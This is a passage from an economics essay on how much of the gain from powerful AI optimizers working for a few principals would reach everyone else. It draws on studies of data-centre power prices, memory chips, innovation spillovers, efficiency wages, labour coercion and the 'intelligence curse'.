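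Household bills may fall instead, because they also cover the fixed costs of existing power lines and plants. A new customer that uses spare capacity helps to pay those costs. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) show that average prices fall if nothing restricts new construction and the running cost of extra power, plus the shadow price of keeping enough capacity available, is below the current average cost.

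Watten and colleagues also estimate that data centres lowered household electricity rates by about 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, because data centres may choose states where they expect cheap power. They therefore use the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and attract data centres, but the 1947 plan should not otherwise affect today's power prices once the analysis controls for population and economic output.

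The 6 per cent figure is fragile. It relies on an estimate for 2015 to 2024 in which the highway plan predicts rather weakly where data centres went. When Watten and colleagues use only the years from 2019, the plan is a better predictor but the estimated effect is half as large, which would imply a fall of about 3 per cent.

In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They linked the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' prices and investments, and found that the data centres raised household electricity rates by 2.1 per cent. That is nearly $4 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, at the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026).

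Other estimates are smaller. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them, in a working paper described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 cost the same household $1.70 a month, about 4 per cent of the total rise in prices, and cost industrial customers $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15 per cent of their increase. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on household bills at the utility level, where rates are set. It estimated a rise of about $0.35 a month or a fall of about $2.00, depending on whether it weighted utilities by their number of households.

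These results conflict less than they seem to. Meeks and colleagues find smaller price rises where the grid came into fuller use, the mechanism that Watten and colleagues rely on. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Nordqvist finds that households were less affected where utilities already used their infrastructure heavily, which fits less well because those utilities should have had less spare capacity.

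### The PJM shortage

Supply has lagged behind demand most clearly at PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, which covers parts of the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. Its grid was already congested when the data centres arrived. E&E News reports that a study for the utilities' trade association found that data centres had raised rates only in PJM's region.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. According to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that oversees the market, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent of the total.

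The effect on current prices is smaller. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on the auctions. A year earlier the price was $76.16, so most of the increase came from other causes or from effects of data centres that the calculation leaves out. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the calculation excludes any effect they had on the price of energy itself or on transmission.

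Much of the auction cost also comes from data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction. Customers are paying for capacity to meet forecast demand, and if the forecast is too high, they will have paid for plants nobody needed.

New electricity supply is slow to respond to demand. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) uses county records from 2010 to 2024 and identifies a lag in grid construction three years after data centres first arrive. The grid operator PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, blames constraints outside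 the market for holding back new supply.

Data centres are only one cause of higher bills nationally. The average household electricity price rose by 6 per cent in 2025. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* lists fuel and wholesale costs as a main cause in 21 states, local distribution networks in 16 and storm repairs in 9. Data centres may contribute to some of these, particularly wholesale costs, so the categories do not show how much of the rise data centres caused.

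Watten and colleagues argue that if the shortages are temporary, utilities can avoid price increases entirely by connecting data centres later or charging them the full extra cost of expanding the grid. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction. Either approach would protect households by making data-centre owners wait or pay more. This is the opportunity cost the saturation argument requires, and it can reach billions of dollars during a shortage.

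### Memory chips

A new electricity customer can lower household bills because rates partly reflect average costs. But memory chips sell at market prices, so extra demand makes them more expensive while supply is short. Phone makers and data centres buy from the same few manufacturers, and a factory line that is making server memory can't make phone memory at the same time.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose by only about 4 per cent, so revenue per unit shipped was about four and a half times as high, although part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

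The market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices to rise again in the fourth quarter, by 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 per cent for NAND, the flash memory used for storage. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the cost. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) adds that, according to TrendForce, manufacturers are moving capacity from phones to servers, phone production is shrinking, and the supply of memory for personal computers may fall in 2027.

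Manufacturers' decisions may also be adding to the DRAM shortage. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over the next two to three quarters. If this is right, demand from AI data centres doesn't account for all of the increase in price.

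The data-centre owners are paying for the shortage too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 50 per cent in 2027, while memory's share rises from 47 to 68 per cent. On those figures, their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 per cent. These companies could use every chip that goes into a phone, at a price several times what it was a year ago.

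The pressure may ease as supply catches up. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast that quarterly increases will shrink to between 0 and 5 per cent by the second half of 2027. Prices would still be at or above their 2026 level, and phone buyers would keep paying them until manufacturers added enough capacity for both groups.

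## When principals get richer, how much of the gain reaches everyone else anyway?

Growth answers the saturation argument if some of its benefits spill over to others. A larger total is not enough, because in the worked example others stayed at 40 even when the principals had ten times the resources. When photocopiers replaced scribes, copier companies made money, but every office that no longer paid for copying by hand also gained, without anyone at the copier companies having to care about those offices.

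In modern market economies, a large share of the gain reaches other people. Most of the gain from a new technology, for example, seems to go to people who had no part in inventing it. But firms in those economies compete with each other and know little about their customers, and a powerful optimizer working for the firms could change both conditions.

### What innovators keep

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates how much of the gain from new technology went to innovators in all American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

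Suppose every firm in an industry can make a product for $100, so competition keeps the price at $100. One firm then finds a way to make it for $80. If the firm can keep 7 per cent of the $20 saving, it charges $81.40 and its customers save $18.60. Seven per cent is Nordhaus's central estimate of what innovators keep in the first year, based on how much profit margins rise when productivity grows faster. Margins rise only a little, and eight versions of the calculation give first-year shares between 5.9 and 10.4 per cent.

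The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the invention or work around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes that it shrinks by 20 per cent a year. But the lower cost of production lasts, so most of the benefit comes after the innovator's share has dwindled. He calculates that innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations, assuming economic growth of 3 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent. His estimates range from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent.

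The erosion rate is a weak point, because Nordhaus could not estimate it together with the initial share and instead chose a figure consistent with data on patent renewals. Other published rates run from 10 to 25 per cent. Innovators' extra profits come to a little over half a per cent of output whichever rate he uses, because a slower erosion rate also lowers his estimate of the initial share.

A more serious limitation is that Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. An owner who puts a billion dollars into research and earns the usual return has kept nothing by this measure, but is still richer. The 2.2 per cent is also an average. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers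 keep much of the gain.

The other 97.8 per cent goes to consumers and other producers, some of whom are principals. If a small group owned most of the economy, much of what one of its companies did not keep would go to its other companies.

### Gains at rivals' expense

A firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, separate the two effects by comparing the technology fields in which listed American firms patent with the product markets in which they sell. A firm's research should mostly help firms that patent similar technologies but sell different products, and mostly hurt firms that sell the same products but use different technologies.

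They estimate that another dollar of research raises the economy's output by about 58 cents a year, while the firm that pays for it gains about 14 cents. By their formula, about 10 of those 14 cents are sales taken from rivals, and less than 4 are extra output from the firm's own research. Other firms gain 54 cents from the new knowledge and lose 10 to competition, a net gain of 44 cents, though a competitor that cannot use the new technology only loses.

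The calculation is rough because it treats all firms as alike in size and in their links to each other, and assumes that half of rivals' losses are lost output rather than lower prices. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used an earlier version of the method in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* and found that social returns were at least twice private returns.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the return to research from data on the whole economy instead of tracing individual spillovers. American research spending is about 2.7 per cent of GDP, and income per head grows by about 1.8 per cent a year. If research causes all of that growth, each dollar spent on it produces more than $10 of benefits at standard discount rates. This figure already subtracts what firms take from each other. But it is much less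 useful for the saturation argument, because average income would rise just as fast if every extra dollar went to the principals.

Benefits can also cross borders. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the United States gets only about half of the productivity gains from its publicly funded civilian research. The foreign gains are concentrated in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The researchers think openly available science partly explains this.

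### What users gain from AI

AI users also seem to get far more than they pay for. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They estimate that the average user would want $124.50 for the month, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Worldwide revenue from these products, excluding sales to businesses, was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

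Nguyen's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates the total value to users at $183 billion in July 2026, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. Growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly. For 2024, Collis compared users' gains of $97 billion with American revenue of about $7 billion and concluded that roughly 93 per cent of the benefit went to consumers.

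The blog post *What AI is actually worth* argues that the true figure for 2026 is closer to $25 billion, and that sellers' revenue already exceeds it. Its best objection is that, across many goods, people ask for about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The post also counts business customers, who spent $37 billion on AI in 2025. Its objection that few ChatGPT users pay $20 a month is weaker, because the rest can use a free version, and their refusal to pay doesn't show what they would pay if they had no alternative.

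The lower figure may be more relevant to the saturation argument, since a seller can take only what customers would pay. Revenue is also a poor measure of what sellers gain, because they have costs. If investors are subsidising AI in the hope of later profits, part of the users' gain is the investors' money, and an optimizer working for those investors would end the subsidy when it stopped being useful.

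The price of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, by the estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

The price of a new capability falls fastest at first, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new capability until competition and better technology bring the price down. Falling prices therefore help people content with last year's capabilities more than those who want the newest. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years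 for mid-range ones, but that flagship models do not follow this pattern.

### Could an optimizer keep the gains in?

Competition is the most obvious reason sellers can't keep all of the gain. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) studies a platform on which AI companies bid to answer users' queries. The winner's margin approaches the difference between its own costs and those of the next-cheapest company that is good enough. In the experiments, margins ranged from 10 to 71 per cent, depending on the task and the quality required. Competition therefore keeps prices down only to about what the next-best seller could charge without losing money. If the principals' system can do for $1 what its nearest rival does for $10, they can charge almost $10, and that limit disappears if they buy the rival.

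Imitation in AI is currently fast. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A system working for the sellers could slow imitators by keeping its best methods secret and selling only the results. It could also stay ahead by inventing faster, but others would still get last year's inventions, which might be very good.

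Patents expire, and inventors must publish their inventions to get them. Secrecy avoids both drawbacks, so an optimizer would probably patent only what rivals were about to discover anyway. De Souza and colleagues find that American defence research raises foreign productivity much less than civilian research does. This is consistent with secrecy keeping the benefits at home, although defence research may also have fewer civilian uses.

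A simplified version of Nordhaus's calculation indicates how much each of these changes would matter. If α is the share that innovators keep at first and λ the rate at which it erodes, then with his growth and discount rates they keep

α × 0.07 / (0.07 + λ)

of the total value. The 0.07 is the discount rate minus the growth rate.

| Initial share | Yearly erosion | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
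| 7% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 0% | 7% |
| 100% | 20% | 26% |
| 90% | 2% | 70% |

The first row uses his central figures and gives a result slightly below the 2.2 per cent he reports. Stopping imitation completely would still leave 93 per cent of the value to others, and so would any other change that affected only erosion. To keep most of the value, sellers would also have to charge customers nearly everything the product is worth to them.

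### One seller and five buyers

Suppose a single company sells an AI service that costs it $1 per customer. Five people would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for it. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, its most profitable price is $6, at which it sells to three people and makes a profit of $15. Its profit would be $14 at a price of $8 and $12 at a price of $4.

Now suppose the company knows exactly what each person would pay and can charge them different prices.

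| Most the buyer would pay | Buyer's gain at a single price of $6 | Buyer's gain at an individual price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $0 |
| $8 | $2 | $0 |
| $6 | $0 | $0 |
| $4 | does not buy | $0 |
| $2 | does not buy | $0 |
| **Company's profit** | **$15** | **$25** |

Individual pricing raises the total gain from $21 to $25, because two more people get a service they value above its cost. But the buyers' part of the gain falls from $6 to zero.

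Sellers today are not very good at charging each customer the most that customer would pay. They don't know what that amount is, and if they charge one person $2 and another $10, the first can buy two and sell one to the second. A capable AI system might infer the amount from each customer's behaviour. It could also prevent resale more easily than a drug company can, because it delivers the service itself and can check who is using it. Buyers could use their own AI systems to try to hide what they would pay, but their success would depend on whose system was better.

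Even perfect individual pricing leaves people as well off as they would have been without the service, which can be above the welfare floor. If they could live at 70 without it and the floor is 40, they stay at 70. To bring them down to 40, the system would have to take away something they already had or make their alternatives worse. Their alternatives could get worse without anyone intending it, for example if cheap AI services drove every other supplier out of business and the owners then raised the price.

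Some benefits are also impossible to sell. In the earlier swamp example, the principals could threaten not to drain the swamp unless the town next door paid, but the town would know that they wanted the mosquitoes gone for their own sake. Such spillovers would persist even under a very powerful optimizer, provided others live close enough to the principals to share them.

### Harmful spillovers

Principals can also harm others as a by-product, for example through pollution or the higher electricity and memory prices near a boom in data centres. The studies of innovation leave out much of this harm. Nguyen notes that pollution can even increase GDP, because people spend money on cleaning it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate omits possible harms from chatbots, such as digital addiction and loss of expertise.

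Econlib's *The problem with Nordhaus* makes the opposite complaint. Carbon fuels powered most American innovation in the late twentieth century, and it asks whether Nordhaus ever weighed the public's 97.8 per cent share of the gains against the harm from emissions. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge the total, but it doesn't help someone who suffers the harm and gets little of the benefit. A welfare floor is supposed to protect that person.

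Suppose a factory earns its owners 100, and its smoke lowers its neighbours' welfare from 100 to 20. Filtering out all the smoke would cost the owners 10, and the cost is proportional to the share of smoke removed. With no welfare floor, a system working only for the owners installs no filters, and the neighbours stay at 20. With a floor of 40, it spends 2.5 to remove a quarter of the smoke, which brings the neighbours to exactly 40. Spending another 7.5 would bring them to 100.

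This is the ceiling effect without any transfer in the ordinary sense. The owners take nothing that belonged to the neighbours and have no use for the smoke, and they save only the price of the filters. If the owners lived next door and lost more than 10 from breathing the smoke, the system would install all the filters.

Optimization may therefore make spillovers worse, on balance, for everyone else. A system that serves only the principals has reason to start charging for benefits that others now get free, but not to pay for preventing harm to them. Better technology could still reduce some harms by accident, for instance if the cleanest source of power also became the cheapest.

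### Rawls's contribution curve

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls draws what he calls the contribution curve, which can represent both kinds of spillover. The horizontal axis shows the prospects of a better-off group, and the vertical axis shows those of the worst off. The curve rises at first because higher rewards encourage the better off to do things that benefit everyone. After it peaks, further gains for the better off come with losses for the worst off. Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only up to the peak.

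For example, suppose the principals have x and others have 50 + 2x − x²/100. When the principals have nothing, others have 50. Both groups gain until the principals have 100 and others have 150. After that, the principals' gains reduce what others have, which is back to 50 when the principals have 200. Rawls would stop at 100. A system working for the principals, required only to keep others at 40 or above, would continue until the principals have about 205 and others have 40, less than the 50 they started with.

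If competition and imitation keep the principals from ever having more than 80, others have 146, which is more than the floor requires. Rawls expected that excessive inequalities would not be the rule in a competitive economy with an open class system. An optimizer that overcame competition and imitation would let the principals move beyond 80, into the range where others lose.

The evidence on innovation doesn't show where the curve peaks. Nordhaus estimates how innovators and everyone else divided past gains, but the curve shows how others would fare if innovators' rewards were higher. Innovators' share could be small whether the curve is rising or falling.

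The curve also treats the worst off as a single group. Rawls calls expectations chain-connected if any advantage to the best off that raises the worst off also raises everyone in between. Higher rewards for entrepreneurs that benefit unskilled workers would then benefit semi-skilled workers too. Rawls accepts that this may not always hold.

Even where people's gains are linked, a gain for the worst off implies a gain for people in the middle, but not the reverse. AI chatbots may be an example of a gain that doesn't reach the worst off. The average American user would want $124.50 to give them up for a month, but half would accept about $11, and 44 per cent of adults did not use generative AI at all in late 2025. Lower prices are also worth little to people with no income to spend.

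## Do principals profit from other people being well off?

Most people get their income from doing work that somebody with money needs done. A factory owner who needs welders gains if they are healthy, skilled and willing to turn up. A shop gains from customers with money to spend, and a government that taxes wages collects more when wages rise. Principals who depend on other people in these ways may spend money on them for purely selfish reasons. In the worked example with a floor of 40, the number k measured this dependence, and other people rose above the floor once k exceeded about 6.3.

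A factory owner needs good welds, but the welders don't have to be better off to produce them. Suppose a free lunch costs the owner $3 a day per welder and raises each welder's daily output by $5, so the owner provides it. If each welder thinks the lunch is worth $4, the owner can also cut the daily wage by $4 without losing anyone. The owner then gains $6 a day from each welder, who is as well off as before.

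### The next-best option

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act in its interest. In its standard case, the worker ends up no better off than with the next-best option, such as another job, a plot of land or unemployment benefit. The employer maximizes profit subject to a participation constraint, meaning the job must be worth at least as much to the worker as that option. If the worker preferred the job, the employer could lower the pay slightly and the worker would still accept, so the most profitable contract makes the job worth exactly as much to the worker as the next-best option.

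This is the saturation argument with the worker's next-best option in place of the welfare floor. If the floor also covers people who refuse work, a worker gets the floor or their next-best option, whichever is higher.

Competition between employers helps workers, just as competition between sellers helps buyers. When ten factories want the same welder, the one that hires the welder has to beat the best offer from the other nine. If one AI system ran all ten for the same owners, it would have no reason to make them bid against each other.

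### Hidden effort and private information

Employers may have to leave workers with more than their next-best option if they can't see how hard the workers try. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives the example of a corporation hiring an executive whose next-best option is worth 5. If the executive makes no effort, profit is 400 half the time and zero otherwise. Hard work raises the chance of the 400 profit to 90 per cent, but the executive dislikes it as much as losing 10.

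1. If the corporation could observe effort, it would pay 15 for hard work. The executive would be left with 5 after the effort, and the corporation would expect to keep 345.
2. The corporation sees only the profit, so it has to pay more after a good result. Hard work makes a good result 40 percentage points likelier, so the bonus must be at least 25 to be worth an effort of 10.
3. If the corporation could fine the executive, it could pay 17.5 after a good result and take 7.5 after a bad one. Expected pay would be 15, and the executive would again be left with 5.
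4. But the executive has no money to pay a fine, so the least the corporation can pay is zero, and it has to pay 25 after a good result. Expected pay is then 22.5, which leaves the executive with 12.5.

Economists call the executive's extra 7.5 a rent, meaning pay above what it takes to get someone to accept the job. The corporation pays it without caring about the executive, because it still expects to keep 337.5, far more than the 195 it would get from a lazy one.

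*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies the idea to a whole labour market. Workers who can easily get an equally good job don't fear dismissal, so employers pay an efficiency wage, which is high enough to make the job worth keeping.

Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides, derives how high it has to be. Let e be what effort costs the worker per year and q the rate at which the employer catches workers who shirk. Shirking saves e a year but adds a risk q of losing the job, so the job has to be worth at least e/q more than unemployment. If e is 5 and the employer catches a shirker once every two years on average, the job has to be worth 10 more. The yearly premium that achieves this is

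(r + b) × e/q,

where r is the interest rate and b the rate at which jobs end for other reasons. With r at 5 per cent and b at 15 per cent, the premium is 2 a year. If better monitoring caught shirkers ten times a year, it would fall to 0.1.

People without jobs don't share in these rents. Employers who pay efficiency wages hire fewer workers, and they turn away applicants who offer to work for less, because those applicants would have little reason to work hard at a lower wage. Under the formula, principals also have a selfish reason to oppose a higher welfare floor, because a generous floor makes unemployment less frightening and employers then have to pay more to get the same effort.

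There is some evidence that employers do this. Acemoglu describes a 1991 study in which Alan Krueger found that fast-food restaurants run by the parent company paid higher wages than those run by franchise owners, who probably watch workers more closely. Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin studied a car manufacturer that paid the same wage at all its plants, and found fewer disciplinary dismissals where that wage was high by local standards. Acemoglu is more sceptical of evidence from wage gaps between whole industries, which could also reflect unpleasant work or differences in ability.

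Workers can also earn rents by knowing something their employer doesn't. Suppose principals want a bridge repaired, and the repair is worth 50 to them. The contractor's costs are equally likely to be 10 or 20, and only the contractor knows which. An offer of 20 always succeeds and leaves the principals with 30. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves them with 20 on average. So they offer 20, and a contractor whose costs are 10 earns a rent of 10.

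All of these rents depend on limits that a capable AI system might remove by watching people work, estimating the contractor's costs, or doing the job itself. According to *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025), employers automate high-rent jobs in particular. The efficiency-wage example shows why. If unemployment is worth 20 a year to the worker and effort costs 5, the employer has to pay 27. A machine that costs 26 a year saves the employer 1, but the worker loses the premium of 2, so together they are worse off. An earlier version of the paper reports that automation destroyed sizable rents in the United States between 1980 and 2016.

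### Scarce labour and serfdom

An employer who needs workers can also make their alternatives worse. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, proposes that serfdom and slavery develop where land is plentiful and labour is scarce. Suppose a peasant can grow 10 units of grain on free land and needs 4 to live. A landowner who wants to hire the peasant has to pay 10, which leaves no profit. If the government ties the peasant to the estate, the landowner can take up to 6. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, although any two can.

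Russia is his main case. From the late fifteenth century the government needed a large army, could not afford to pay it, and gave its soldiers land instead. The land was worth little without people to farm it. In 1552 Russia began to conquer the Volga region, and peasants left the centre of the country for the better soil there. Richer landowners also outbid the soldiers for the peasants who stayed. Russian peasants were free before 1550, but a hundred years later the government had taken away their right to move, and they were serfs.

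On this theory, serfdom becomes pointless when population growth pushes wages down to subsistence. If a free labourer will work for 4 units of grain, the landowner gains nothing by owning the labourer. The serfs then become "free provided they stay poor".

Domar admits that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom, because the outcome also depends on what the government does. The American North had plenty of land and became a region of family farms. The Black Death is a bigger problem for his theory, because it killed so many people that labour became scarce, yet serfdom did not return to England. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the objections of historians who argue that scarcity weakened serfdom, because peasants could leave for vacant holdings elsewhere.

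In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model how scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer chooses an amount of force, g, which can include guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer. A worker who refuses the employer's offer gets u − g, where u is the value of the worker's next-best option. The employer therefore has to offer only u − g, and the worker ends up with that amount.

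The employer can't observe effort, and pays a wage only when the work succeeds. Each extra unit of force saves a unit of pay when the work succeeds, so the expected saving is a, the chance of success. Suppose that g units of force cost the employer g²/20, so the next unit costs about g/10. The employer adds force until that cost equals the expected saving, at g = 10a. That is 8 if the work succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and 5 if it succeeds half the time. Since more effort makes success more likely, employers who get more effort out of their workers also use more force on them.

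In the model, better alternatives (a higher u) protect workers by leading the employer to use less force. Workers with good alternatives are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort. The work then succeeds less often, so the employer saves less by using force.

A higher price for the product increases coercion, because each success is worth more to the principal. Scarce labour tends to raise the price and also improve workers' alternatives, so it increases coercion only if the price effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this explains why eastern and western Europe diverged after their populations fell. Western peasants could leave for the towns. Serfdom spread in eastern Europe, which had fewer and weaker towns and strong western demand for its crops.

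In one large test, Domar's effect was the stronger. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker meant more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Serfdom already existed there, so the result is weak evidence on whether scarce labour creates it.

Employers can also get the government to worsen workers' alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler) studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In its model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail small farmers who have settled on land they don't own, so that plantation work becomes their best remaining option.

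Other results of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model are discouraging for anyone who hopes powerful principals will need other people. Coerced workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because their effort is worth more and the employer uses more force to get it. They are also worse off when force is cheaper. If the employer could dictate effort directly, each unit of force would save a full unit of pay. In the example, g would rise to 10, and better alternatives would no longer reduce it. An AI system that monitors workers perfectly could therefore take away both their rents and the protection that better alternatives give them.

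Suppose a group of farmers can live at a welfare level of 70, the floor is 40, and the principals want their labour. If force takes few enough resources, the principals' system will use 30 units of it and the farmers will end up at 40. If the principals had no use for the farmers or their land, the farmers would stay at 70. In this model, employers don't compete for workers and nobody stops them from using force, so it doesn't describe most labour markets today.

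### Is AI replacing workers yet?

Principals who don't need anyone's labour have no reason to force people to work, but they also have no reason to keep them healthy or educated. The economy is still far from that point. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarise payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the economy.

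Young workers are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. The most exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, and a year earlier this gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

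Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them or cutting base pay. The losses are in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to assist workers.

The full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, describes these patterns but does not establish that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

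### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would destroy the incentive to invest in people. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, mobile citizens pay more tax, and companies offer good salaries because they need skilled staff. If AI systems produced nearly all the income, neither would get a return on such spending. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse than their wealth would suggest.

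Customers are useful to a business when they can offer something its owners want, and for most people that has been the product of their work. If the owners of an automated economy gave people $100 to spend in the owners' shops, the owners would get the $100 back but lose the goods. Drago and Laine expect the owners to trade land, energy, computing power and robots with each other instead.

The evidence from resource-rich countries is mixed. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. This is a weak example, because nobody earns income from minerals still in the ground, and the country has also been through decades of war and upheaval.

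Some political scientists expect rulers with such income to buy popularity with generous welfare, while others expect them to keep the money and neglect everyone else. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman, which supports the first view, with Equatorial Guinea, which supports the second. Each country had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each from then on. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people are still extremely poor.

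Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much the rulers had to fear from revolt, so Oman's rulers needed their people not to revolt, even though they didn't need their people's work. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but expect AI to make revolts much easier to suppress.

Norway escaped the curse in another way. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and the Congo gets about a third from mining, so the share of revenue from resources isn't a reliable guide to how a government treats its people.

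The comparison with oil may understate the problem in two respects. An oil field doesn't make a nurse or an engineer less useful, so even an oil state has some reason to train them. AI that did their jobs better would remove that reason. Oil also runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. But AI could also make schools and clinics much cheaper to run, and a ruler who cared a little about his subjects might then do more for them than the rulers of Equatorial Guinea have.

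### Who would earn the income?

Rich people's savings have helped workers in the past by adding to the capital they work with, which is everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and software. When hammers are plentiful and workers are scarce, for example, hammers lose value and labour gains it. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would end this benefit to workers.

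Suppose 100 machines earn their owners 10 each, or 1,000 in total, and the owners then build another 100. If the machines need workers and no extra workers are available, each machine might earn only 4, or 800 in total. Wages rise because employers compete for people to run the machines. But if robots can run the machines, each might still earn 8, or 1,600 in total. Trammell and Patel argue that the first case describes the past, when capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. They expect the second to describe a fully automated economy, where that share would approach 100 per cent.

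Few people own much of the capital that would gain. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent own no shares. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to import machines and employ underused workers.

However, wages can rise even as workers' share of output falls. If output is 100 and workers get 60 per cent, they have 60. If output grows to 10,000 and their share falls to 1 per cent, they have 100. Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with inequality, but whether someone stays above a welfare floor depends on how much they have, not on their share.

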